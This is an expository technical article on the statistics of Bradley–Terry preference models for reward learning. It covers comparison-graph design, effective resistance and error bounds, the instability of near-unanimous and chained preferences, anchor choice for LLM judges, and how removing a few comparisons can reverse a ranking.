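The smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is zero because of the free constant. The second smallest, $\lambda_2$, is the curvature in the flattest direction that changes the gaps. Graph theorists call it the algebraic connectivity because it is zero if the graph is disconnected.

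### Rewards as voltages

Suppose chance gives item $i$ a few extra wins, $s_i$, at the expense of other items. The best fit must reproduce the new win counts. If the changes are small, the fitted rewards therefore shift by amounts $\delta r$ that solve $H\,\delta r = s$. This is an inverse problem like the two-line system, with $H$ as the matrix of coefficients.

Electrical networks obey the same equations. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) builds its theory on this correspondence. Each item is a junction, and each compared pair is a wire with conductance (the reciprocal of resistance) $c_{ij}$. The shifts in reward are voltages, and the extra wins are currents fed in from outside. Turning one loss by $i$ against $j$ into a win gives $i$ one more win and $j$ one fewer, which corresponds to one unit of current entering at $i$ and leaving at $j$.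 The gap between their rewards then changes by the effective resistance $R_{ij}$, the resistance of the single wire that could replace the whole network between those two junctions. For the 90–10 pair, $R$ is 1/9, or 0.11, which matches the size of the earlier drop from 2.20 to 2.09.

The same resistance gives the variance of the estimated gap. Each comparison adds variance $p(1-p)$ to the win counts of its two items, in opposite directions, so the covariance matrix of the chance wins $s$ is $H$ itself. The rewards are $\delta r = H^{+}s$, where $H^{+}$ is the inverse of $H$ with the free constant left out. Their covariance is therefore $H^{+}HH^{+} = H^{+}$, and

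$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) \approx H^{+}_{ii} + H^{+}_{jj} - 2H^{+}_{ij} = R_{ij}.$$

This calculation approximates the logistic curve as a straight line over the range of the errors. Han and colleagues prove that it becomes exact in the limit of many items, provided the true rewards stay within a fixed range and the graph is well enough connected. The error in a gap, divided by $\sqrt{R_{ij}}$, then approaches a standard normal distribution.

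As in any circuit, resistances add along a chain of wires, and conductances add when wires run side by side. By Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, adding or thickening a wire never increases the resistance between any two points. Adding comparisons anywhere in the graph therefore never makes a gap less certain, as long as the Bradley–Terry model holds, but moving comparisons from one pair to another can.

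### Ten answers and 900 comparisons

Suppose ten answers are so similar that annotators would split about evenly on every pair. One option is to arrange the answers in a chain and have annotators judge each of the nine neighbouring pairs 100 times. Each link then has a conductance of 25 and a resistance of 0.04. The resistance between the two ends is nine times that, 0.36, so the standard error of the estimated reward gap between them is 0.6.

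Another plan spreads the 900 comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs, 20 each, which gives every link a conductance of 5. Any two answers are then connected by their direct link and by eight routes that each pass through one other answer. Each of these routes has two links in a row, so its conductance is 2.5. (By symmetry, the eight answers in between all have the same voltage, so no current flows among them.) The total conductance is $5 + 8 \times 2.5 = 25$, so the resistance is 0.04 and every gap has a standard error of 0.2. Annotators would have to judge a pair 100 times to get the same precision from direct comparisons alone.

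For the ends of the chain, a 95% interval around a gap of zero runs from about −1.2 to 1.2, which corresponds to winning percentages from 24% to 76%. With all pairs compared, the range is 40% to 60%. The table adds three other ways of dividing the same 900 comparisons among pairs.

| Compared pairs | Comparisons per pair | Largest standard error of a gap | $\lambda_2$ | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
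| Chain | 100 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 40 |
| Two groups of five, joined by one pair | 43 | 0.41 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Ring | 90 | 0.33 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Star (one answer against each of the others) | 100 | 0.28 | 25 | 10 |
| All 45 pairs | 20 | 0.20 | 50 | 1 |

Joining the ends of the chain to make a ring almost halves the largest standard error, even though each compared pair then gets fewer comparisons. In the two-group plan, all the information about how the groups compare comes from one pair.

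The condition number in the last column is the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian divided by $\lambda_2$. In the chain, the worst-determined pattern is a gradual drift in reward from one end to the other, which has a curvature of 2.4 because each link covers only a small part of the drift. The best-determined pattern alternates up and down from answer to answer and has a curvature of 98, so the ratio is 40. When annotators compare every pair equally often, all patterns have the same curvature and the ratio is 1. These ratios are not directly comparable with the 4,000 of the two nearly parallel lines, because the Laplacian applies the forward map from rewards to log-odds and then its transpose, which squares the condition number. The chain's forward map has a condition number of only about 6.

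Inferred rewards can be imprecise even when the condition number is low. If annotators judge every pair ten times as often, the condition number stays the same, but all standard errors shrink by a factor of about 3. The ring and the star have nearly equal condition numbers, but $\lambda_2$ is three times as large for the star.

In all five plans, the variance of a gap averages 0.04 over the comparisons that annotators made. By a theorem about electrical networks, the sum of $c_{ij}R_{ij}$ over all links is always the number of items minus one, here 9, and the total conductance is 225 in every plan. The chain would therefore look as accurate as the complete design if each were tested on new judgements of the pairs already compared in it. The difference appears only in gaps between answers that nobody compared directly.

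### What no method can avoid

A cleverer fitting method cannot make up for a bad choice of pairs. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) show this in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* using minimax bounds, which are bounds on the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. They assume a connected graph, pairs chosen in advance, independent choices, and true rewards within a known bound. The noise can follow the Bradley–Terry model or any model in a wider family that includes Thurstone's, which replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal.

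For $d$ items and $n$ comparisons, their results depend on how one measures error. Averaged over the compared pairs, the squared error in the gaps is of order $d/n$ for every connected graph, and maximum likelihood achieves it. This is the general version of the 0.04 that all five plans share. The total squared error of the rewards themselves does depend on the graph. With $L$ for the Laplacian in which each link's weight is its share of the comparisons, they prove that

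$$\text{constant}\times\frac{d^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{worst-case total squared error} \;\le\; \text{constant}\times\frac{d}{\lambda_2(L)\,n}.$$

The lower bound holds for any method once $n$ is large enough, and the upper bound holds for maximum likelihood. The two bounds have the same order for complete graphs and stars, so those designs are optimal up to a constant factor. For chains, rings and two groups joined by one pair, a sharper lower bound is of order $d^3/n$ and the upper bound is of order $d^4/n$. The resistance formula is consistent with the lower end of that range. When preferences are split almost evenly, the formula gives the chain $(d+1)/3$ times the total squared error of the complete design, which is 3.7 times for ten answers and 334 times for a thousand.

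Comparing every pair among a thousand answers would take 499,500 comparisons. The optimal rate also holds for expanders, which are sparse graphs with no bottlenecks in which each answer has a fixed number of links. An expander with ten links per answer needs only 5,000 pairs. Shah and colleagues recommend such graphs when only a small number of comparisons is possible.

They also tested five graphs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In each of three experiments, 140 workers judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities. The complete graph generally gave the lowest error and the chain the highest. The error could be measured because the true values were known, which is not the case for preferences.

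Bounds based on $\lambda_2$ can be too pessimistic, because one badly determined pattern need not affect most gaps. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, replace the eigenvalue with resistance. They assume that annotators compare each linked pair $k$ times and that the exponentials of the true rewards, $e^{r_i}$, differ by a factor of at most $b$. Their method fits the rewards to the observed log-odds by least squares. If $\Omega$ is the average resistance between two items when every link has a resistance of 1, the relative error in the exponentials is at most of order

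$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{\Omega}{k}},$$

apart from a factor that depends on the desired confidence. They also prove that no method can have a worst-case error below the order of $\sqrt{\Omega/k}$.

The improvement is large for some graphs. On a square grid of $N$ items, an earlier eigenvalue bound grows in proportion to $N$, while the resistance bound grows only logarithmically, because a grid has many routes between any two items. However, the theorem requires $k$ to be at least on the order of the number of links that lie on routes between two items, so it is of little use for preference data in which annotators judge each pair once.

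Han and colleagues cover that case. They show that, with high probability, the error in every gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log N} + \frac{(\log N)^2}{\lambda_2},$$

provided the true rewards stay within a fixed range and $\lambda_2$ grows faster than $(\log N)^2$. The resistance term is specific to the pair. The other term is the price of treating the logistic curve as straight, and it depends on the connectivity of the whole graph. An earlier bound, in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021), also covers general graphs but gets worse when some items have many more comparisons than others. The new one has no such penalty.

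The connectivity term can dominate the error bound. Suppose annotators compare each of many answers $m$ times with a reference answer A and $m$ times with another, B, but never compare A with B. Every answer adds a route between A and B, so the resistance between them falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. But each answer's reward is estimated from only $2m$ comparisons, and because the logistic function is curved, errors in these estimates bias the estimated gap between A and B. The bound therefore keeps a term of order $1/m$, up to logarithmic factors, however many answers there are. Han and colleagues use this design to show that their bound is nearly tight.

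Their results give a simple approximation for well-connected graphs where each pair is compared at most once. When choices split almost evenly, the variance of the estimated reward gap between items $i$ and $j$ is about $4/n_i + 4/n_j$, where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of comparisons that involve each item. The rest of the graph is so well connected that it adds little to the variance. For two answers with 200 comparisons each, the standard error is 0.2. If one of them has only 20, it is 0.47, and further comparisons of the other answer barely reduce it.

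Dividing the data into categories has a similar effect. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) studies leaderboards that rank chatbots separately for tasks such as coding and creative writing. With ten categories, each averages a tenth of the votes, so the variance of a typical gap is ten times as large, and larger still in categories with fewer votes. The paper finds that separate Bradley–Terry fits are unstable for this reason. Its alternative assumes that a few underlying skills explain the scores in all categories, so votes in one category also help estimate scores in the others. On data for thirty chatbots in ten categories, this method identified the top models much more reliably when votes were scarce.

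### Indirect evidence depends on the choice model

Resistance measures error correctly only if reward gaps add up along a route, as Bradley–Terry assumes. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. But annotators may recognize the better answer 75% of the time no matter how much better it is, and then A would beat C only 75% of the time.

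*Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies models of this weaker kind, which assume an order of quality but no numerical rewards. It proves that under these models a connected graph no longer guarantees accurate estimation, even with unlimited judgements of every linked pair. The star is one of the best designs under the Bradley–Terry model, because each answer's winning percentage against the central answer fixes its reward. But under the weaker models, every answer better than the centre might beat it 75% of the time, and then the comparisons identify the better answers but not their order. The paper also finds that assigning answers to positions in the graph at random makes accurate estimation possible again for many common graphs, though not all.

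Errors in the model therefore affect a design with many direct comparisons less. But even when annotators compare all 45 pairs of ten answers equally often, indirect routes supply 80% of the conductance between any two answers.

### From items to features

A reward model computes all its rewards from shared parameters, so comparisons involving one answer can help estimate the reward of another, even when no chain of comparisons connects the two. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse the simplest such model in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, where the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ fixed features. In practice, the features might be the output of a language model with its last layer removed.

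Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$. The role of the Laplacian passes to the covariance matrix of these differences,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top .$$

If each answer has its own feature, equal to 1 for that answer and 0 for all others, $\Sigma$ is exactly the Laplacian in which each link's weight is its share of the comparisons. When $\Sigma$ is invertible, Zhu and colleagues show that the error $e$ in the fitted weights satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

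$$\sqrt{e^\top \Sigma\, e} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}} .$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take within the assumed bounds on features and weights. The left-hand side is the typical error in the gaps of the compared pairs, and its bound again doesn't depend on which pairs are compared. The error in the weights can be larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$.

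For example, suppose annotators make 1,000 comparisons with nearly even splits. The two answers in each pair typically differ by about one unit in thoroughness and one unit in length, and these differences have a correlation of 0.98. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are then 1.98 and 0.02. If one answer in a new pair is a unit more thorough and a unit longer, the estimated reward gap has a standard error of 0.06. If one answer is a unit more thorough but the other is a unit longer, the standard error is 0.63, ten times as large.

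More comparisons of the same kind would reduce both errors slowly. Choosing pairs in which the features do not move together is much more effective. If 100 of the 1,000 comparisons are of this kind, the standard error falls from 0.63 to 0.19. Zhu and colleagues describe a general version of this strategy, in which annotators next judge the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst.

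The theory assumes known, fixed features. Ordinary reward-model training updates the whole network, so $\Sigma$ changes during training and depends on the labels as well as the choice of pairs.

### Connectivity between training and use

In the example, the poorly determined direction matters only if the reward model later has to compare answers that differ in that direction. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of connectivity that takes this into account and applies to any class of reward functions, including neural networks. In its general form, it is

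$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \min_{f,\,g}\; \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over training pairs}}{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over test pairs}},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are two rewards from the class and $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ are the gaps that they assign to a pair. If the value is tiny, two rewards can nearly agree on all the training pairs and still differ widely on the test pairs. For separate items and uniformly chosen test pairs, the measure is proportional to the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph. For weighted sums of features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ after rescaling the features so that the test pairs vary equally in every direction. In the example of thoroughness and length, it is 0.02 if the two features vary independently in the test pairs.

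Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the test gaps is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\left(\text{complexity of the class} + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $M$ depends on the largest reward allowed. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward, that rewards are bounded and that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It describes the worst direction, so the actual error can be much smaller. With a connectivity of 0.02, the bound is 50 times as large as with a connectivity of 1, whereas the resistance-style calculation for the two features gives an average squared error 25 times as large as with uncorrelated training pairs.

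An error in the estimated gap between two rewards reverses their predicted order only if it is larger than the true gap, or margin. Accuracy therefore depends on margins as well as connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues tested both on synthetic data with 16 items and known rewards. When they replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which enlarged the smallest margins, models trained on few comparisons became substantially more accurate. They then kept the reward fixed and changed how the losing answers were drawn. Drawing almost only very bad or very good answers reduced connectivity more than a hundredfold and led to poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

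They also measured connectivity on four real datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, SHP comes from Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. For each dataset, they used 10,000 comparisons to train a linear reward on the outputs of a frozen copy of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They evaluated all four rewards on the same UltraFeedback test pairs.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
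|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has higher accuracy than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins. This fits the theory, since its comparisons cover the test pairs better. But connectivity alone does not determine the accuracy ranking. SHP has the highest connectivity, while UltraFeedback has the highest accuracy and the largest margins. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, yet its accuracy is no lower.

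Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin from other differences between the datasets, such as who made the choices and how carefully. The margins are calculated from the learned rewards because the true rewards are unknown. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so accuracy here means agreement with that model rather than with people.

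Connectivity would be 1 if the training and test pairs had exactly the same distribution, but in the table it is only 0.0009 for UltraFeedback on its own test set. This is probably because the linear reward has thousands of features, and 10,000 comparisons leave some combinations of them almost uncovered. A larger class of rewards that includes the linear ones cannot have higher connectivity, because connectivity is a minimum over pairs of functions and the larger class adds more pairs.

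## Why do near-unanimous preferences make inferred rewards unstable?

When annotators almost always prefer the same one of two answers, even many direct comparisons can leave the reward gap between the answers poorly determined. The gap depends on exactly how rarely the other answer wins, and one or two labels may decide that.

The Bradley–Terry model infers the gap from the win probability $p$ as the log-odds, and the slope of the log-odds is

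$$\frac{d}{dp}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac1p + \frac1{1-p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope of the reward gap with respect to $p$ is 4 at an even split and about 101 at 99%. An error of one percentage point in $p$ therefore moves the gap by 0.04 at an even split and by about 1 at 99%. The number of comparisons needed to estimate the gap to a given precision grows in proportion to the slope.

| Win probability | Reward gap | Slope | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.33 |
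|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 11 | 100 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 101 | 900 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1,001 | 9,000 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 10,001 | 90,000 |

When the preference rate rises from 99% to 99.99%, the inferred reward gap doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. In 100 comparisons, the expected number of losses falls from 1 to 0.01, a difference of about one label. If the record is 99 wins and 1 loss, changing one win to a loss lowers the inferred gap to 3.9, while changing the only loss to a win makes it infinite.

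Smaller sampling error in the estimate of $p$ near 100% partly offsets the steep slope. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of that estimate is 5 percentage points at an even split and 1 point at 99%. The standard error of the gap therefore rises only fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.0, although the slope is 25 times steeper. Other errors don't shrink near 100%. If annotators click the wrong button 1% of the time, a true preference of 99.99% looks like 98.99%, and the inferred gap halves from 9.2 to 4.6. The same error rate turns 75% into 74.5%, which lowers the gap only from 1.10 to 1.07.

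Near-unanimous choices give the strongest evidence of which answer is better, even though they give the least precise estimate of how much better it is. After 100 comparisons, the reward gap of 4.6 at 99% agreement is more than four standard errors from zero, while the gap of 0.4 at 60% is only two. This fits the finding of Pukdee and colleagues that rewards with large margins are easier to learn.

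### Predicting a pair that nobody compared

The size of a gap matters when a model combines it with another to predict a third. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse the simplest case. Annotators compare A with C and C with B, but never A with B. Reward gaps add, so the odds multiply, and the Bradley–Terry prediction for the unseen pair is

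$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{(1-p_{AC})(1-p_{CB})}{p_{AC}\,p_{CB}}}.$$

Its derivative with respect to the first known probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_{AB}}{\partial p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{CB}(1-p_{CB})}{(p_{AC}+p_{CB}-2p_{AC}\,p_{CB}-1)^2}.$$

Xu and Kankanhalli call a function $M$-sensitive to one of its inputs at a point if the derivative there is larger than $M$ in absolute value. In their main example, A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, so C is a poor answer that loses to both. The derivative is then about 22. If two training runs learn slightly different values for the A–C preference, perhaps because of randomness in the optimization, they can disagree completely about A and B:

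| A beats C | Gap between A and C | Gap between A and B | A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 3.90 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 5.32 | 99.5% |

The published paper gives the last probability as 0.96 in one place and 0.95 in another, but its formula yields 0.995. The conference poster by Xu and Kankanhalli has the correct value, 0.9951. The correction makes the contrast with 50% slightly larger.

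The instability comes from subtracting one large, uncertain number from another. B's reward is 3.9 above C's, and A's is between 3.9 and 9.2 above C's. This happens only when the two strong preferences oppose each other. If A beat C 99% of the time and C beat B 99% of the time, A would beat B 99.99% of the time, and the derivative would be only 0.01. If C and B were evenly matched, the derivative would be exactly 1.

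Both preferences also have to be extreme. As $p_{AC}$ approaches 1, the derivative approaches $(1-p_{CB})/p_{CB}$, which is 49 when C beats B 2% of the time and 999 when it does so 0.1% of the time, so the derivative has no upper bound. Xu and Kankanhalli prove this for any model in which the choice probability is a smooth, symmetric function of the reward gap that rises from 0 to 1. Such a curve has to flatten at both ends. The derivative is the curve's slope at the A–B gap divided by its slope at the A–C gap, and the second slope can be arbitrarily close to zero while the first stays fixed. The derivative is therefore also unbounded in Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve.

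How common are such combinations? If one plots the two known probabilities as the sides of a unit square, the region in which the prediction is $M$-sensitive to $p_{AC}$ has the area

$$\frac12\ln\frac{M-1}{M+1} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt M}\ln\frac{\sqrt M+1}{\sqrt M-1} \qquad (M>1).$$

This is 7.4% of the square for $M=2$ and 0.3% for $M=10$. These areas would be frequencies only if all combinations were equally likely, but real reward models often produce probabilities near 0 or 1. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two reward models on 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave 57% of the pairs a probability below 10% or above 90%, and a smaller OpenAssistant model did so for 18%.

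Some of this is probably overconfidence. When the Nvidia model gave one answer at least a 90% chance of being preferred, the annotator chose the other answer 31% of the time. If the model's probabilities had been accurate for these annotators, that figure would have been at most 10%. So extreme outputs from a reward model don't show that people were nearly unanimous, although the arithmetic of chaining still applies to those outputs.

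### Experiments with language models

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in language models trained with direct preference optimization. They invented choices among dogs, cats and birds in which the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. Across the datasets, the second animal's win rate against the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and the data never compared the first with the third. After training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset, they asked the model 200 times which of two animals it preferred.

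The unseen preference between the first and third animals sometimes swung from near 0% to near 100% after a fairly small change in the data. When the first two animals were evenly matched instead, that preference roughly followed the second animal's win rate against the third, as the formula predicts. A second language model, zephyr-7b-alpha, showed similar jumps.

The results only partly match the theory. When the first animal is preferred to the second 99% of the time, the formula predicts that the preference between the first and third changes mostly while the second rarely beats the third. The predicted chance of preferring the first to the third is already 84% when the second beats the third 5% of the time, and 92% at 10%. Some of the observed jumps happened outside this low range. The formula assumes that each animal has one fixed reward, but a trained language model may not behave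 that way. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the models' existing biases or optimization difficulties may explain the jumps.

Their other demonstration uses the Nvidia reward model and a question about poisons. One safe answer beat a harmful answer with a probability of 99.9%, and a reworded version of it beat the same harmful answer with a probability of 98.2%. Against a second harmful answer, the probability fell from 95% for the original to 44% for the reworded version. Converting the probabilities to rewards shows that the model scored the reworded answer 3.3 lower than the original. This large change barely affected the first comparison because the original was almost certain to win, so the drop in the second comparison looks like magnification. The example therefore illustrates sensitivity to wording more than a problem with inference from comparisons.

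### Reward error and probability error

For the pairs that annotators actually compared, doubling the gap from 4.6 to 9.2 changes the predicted probability by just one percentage point. A test on similar pairs would hardly register it. This is the earlier distinction between reconstruction error and residual, with the logistic curve as the cause. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, write the relation as

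$$\text{reward error} \approx \frac{\text{probability error}}{\sigma'(d)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma'(d)} = e^{d} + 2 + e^{-d},$$

where $d$ is the true gap. The conversion factor grows exponentially with the gap. For this reason, earlier guarantees for methods that collect comparisons during training required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the range of the rewards.

One of their experiments shows how a win probability can stop being informative while the reward still varies. They trained a language model in rounds, collecting new comparisons each time. In one version, both answers in each pair came from the current model, and in the other, one answer came from the original, weaker model. After the third round, the two versions beat the original model 91% and 89% of the time, but their average rewards were about 0.0 and −2.6. (The table for this experiment seems to have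 these rewards swapped, since the text and the main results both point to the higher reward for the first version.) When a model already beats a weak opponent about 90% of the time, further wins over it provide little information about how to improve.

The change from 99% to 99.99% is arguably not small. It is only one percentage point, but A loses a hundred times less often, and the likelihood reflects that fall. A record of 99–1 is 37 times more probable under a reward gap of 4.6 than under a gap of 9.2, so a model fitted carefully to that record would not drift from one to the other by accident. With 100,000 comparisons, the two gaps predict 1,000 losses and 10 losses, which are easy to tell apart. Inferred rewards are still unstable when each pair has only a few comparisons, as is usual in preference datasets, or when the data contain errors such as careless clicks that more data do not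 remove.

### Comparing answers of similar quality

The chained prediction becomes stable once annotators compare A and B directly. Suppose A beats C in 99 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 98 of 100. Relabelling A's one loss as a win raises the predicted chance that A beats B from 67% to 100%. If annotators also compare A with B 100 times and A wins 67 of them, the same relabelling raises the prediction only from 67% to 68%.

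In the electrical analogy, the direct link has a conductance of 22 from 100 comparisons, while the route through C has a conductance of 0.66 from 200. Even ten direct comparisons would give more than three times as much information about A and B as the 200 comparisons with C.

This makes the star design less reliable. It did well earlier because all the answers were about equally good. If every outer answer instead beats the centre 98% of the time, the standard error of the reward gap between two outer answers rises from 0.28 to 1.0.

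Many chatbot benchmarks use a star design, in which a judge compares one "anchor" model with each of the others. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 chatbots as anchors on 750 prompts, with language models as judges, and compared each anchor's ranking with the ranking from all possible pairs. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the ranking from a middling anchor, Gemma 3 27B, ordered 5 of the 231 pairs of chatbots differently from the all-pairs ranking. The number was 21 with the strongest model, o3, as the anchor and 20 with a weak one, Llama 4 Maverick.

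OpenAI's o3 beat every other chatbot on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts give no information about how the losers rank among themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that with o3 as the anchor, detecting a small difference between two chatbots (a 55–45 split of the prompts on which their results against the anchor differ) would take 1,372 prompts. Even with all 750 prompts, rankings anchored on o3 agreed less with human rankings than those from the average anchor did. Sampling error may therefore not be the whole explanation. The ranking would also depend on the anchor if judges had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

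When two answers really are far apart, comparing them through intermediate answers reduces the number of comparisons needed. Estimating a gap of 9.2 with a standard error of 0.33 takes about 90,000 direct comparisons. If three other answers divide the gap into four steps of 2.3, about 1,700 comparisons split among the steps give the same precision. Each step is a preference of about 91%, where the logistic curve is much less flat than it is at the full gap. This is why a chain works well here, even though it was the worst design for ten equally good answers.

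Chen and colleagues use a similar idea in their algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the model that supplies the second answer in each pair with an improved one, so that the two answers stay close in quality. They prove that the number of comparisons the algorithm needs grows with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially. Ignoring constants, the seventh power is smaller than the exponential only for ranges above about 21, so the theorem shows that exponential growth is avoidable but does not guarantee fewer comparisons at ordinary ranges.

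Xu and Kankanhalli suggest another remedy, which is to ask annotators to rank more than two answers at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by assuming that people pick the best answer first, then the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{u=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_u}}{e^{r_u} + e^{r_{u+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}}.$$

They treat the probability of one ranking as a function of the probabilities of others and find a sensitive region with an area of $\beta^2/(6\alpha M^2)$, where $\alpha > 1$ and $\beta < 1$ depend on the remaining preferences. The Bradley–Terry area is at least twice as large, at about $1/(3M^2)$ for large $M$. They conclude that longer rankings make preference models more robust but cost more to collect.

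However, the two areas measure the sensitivity of different things. The Plackett–Luce model implies the same pairwise probabilities as Bradley–Terry, so inference from only the A–C and C–B preferences would be just as unstable. Rankings help in this example simply because an annotator who ranks A, B and C has to compare A with B.

Where direct comparisons are not available, Xu and Kankanhalli see a trade-off between modelling strong preferences faithfully, which means accepting the sensitivity, and weakening them, for instance with a training loss that caps the implied gap. They think faithful modelling may suit a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, while weakening the preferences may suit a general-purpose model that will have to handle many unfamiliar pairs.

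## How few comparisons must be removed to change a ranking?

A standard error describes how much a reward gap would vary if annotators made a new set of comparisons. One can also keep the existing set and look for the few comparisons that a result depends on most. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) defines the maximum influence perturbation as the largest possible change in a result when at most a given fraction of the data is removed. For a ranking, the natural question is how few comparisons must be removed to put the second-placed item first.

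Broderick and colleagues developed the idea for economics, where surveys miss some people for non-random reasons and governments apply the findings to somewhat different populations. One of their examples is a study of microcredit among about 16,500 households in Mexico. The estimated effect on business profits was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88, and removing a single household made the estimate positive.

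Finding the exact set of data points whose removal changes the result most would mean refitting the model without each possible set. There are over a billion ways to remove four of 400 data points, so at one second per fit the search would take more than 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead estimate the effect of removing each data point separately and add up the estimates.

### The effect of one removal

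Give each comparison a weight $w_n$, which is 1 if it stays in the data and 0 if it does not. Let $y_n$ be 1 if the first item won and 0 if the second did. Let $x_n$ be a vector with a 1 for the first item, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. If $r$ lists the fitted rewards, the first item's predicted chance of winning is $p_n = \sigma(x_n^\top r)$. At the best fit, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero:

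$$\sum_n w_n\,(y_n - p_n)\,x_n = 0.$$

A small increase in one weight $w_n$ changes this sum directly, at the rate $(y_n-p_n)x_n$. It also moves the rewards, which changes the sum at a rate set by the information matrix $H = \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,x_n x_n^\top$. The two effects have to cancel, so

$$(y_n - p_n)\,x_n - H\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial w_n} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial w_n} = (y_n-p_n)\,H^{-1}x_n .$$

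(Fixing one item's reward at zero makes $H$ invertible.) Removing the comparison lowers its weight by 1. Write the gap between items $i$ and $j$ as $c^\top r$, where $c$ has a 1 for $i$, a −1 for $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\text{change in the gap} \approx -(y_n - p_n)\; c^\top H^{-1} x_n .$$

This is the influence of comparison $n$ on the gap. To test whether $i$'s lead over $j$ is fragile, one sorts the comparisons by influence, adds up the most negative values until their total exceeds the lead in magnitude, and refits the model without those comparisons. If the refit puts $j$ ahead, the reversal is certain, even if the influence estimates were rough.

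Suppose chatbots A and B have each faced a weaker chatbot, C, 1,000 times. A won 900 times and B won 899 times, so A's inferred reward is 0.011 higher than B's. With C's reward fixed at zero, $H$ is diagonal, with entries 90.0 for A and 90.8 for B.

| Removed vote | Number of such votes | Estimated change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A beat C | 900 | −0.0011 |
| A lost to C | 100 | +0.0100 |
| B beat C | 899 | +0.0011 |
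| B lost to C | 101 | −0.0099 |

Removing two of the 2,000 votes, both losses for B, should reduce A's lead by about 0.020, which is more than enough to reverse it. Refitting without those votes confirms this, putting B ahead by 0.009. Someone who could remove only A's wins would need to remove ten to reverse the order.

The formula treats $H$ as fixed, but removing a comparison also changes $H$. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) applies a standard correction, dividing the estimate by $1-h_n$, where $h_n = p_n(1-p_n)\,x_n^\top H^{-1}x_n$ is the comparison's leverage. In the example, the leverage is 0.001, so the correction changes the estimate by only about 0.1%.

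### Why some votes count for more

The first factor in the formula, $y_n-p_n$, measures how surprising the result was. If a chatbot wins 90% of the time, a loss has a surprise of 0.9 and a win only 0.1, so B's losses count about nine times as much as A's wins. If a chatbot beats an opponent 98% of the time, a loss to that opponent counts 49 times as much as a win.

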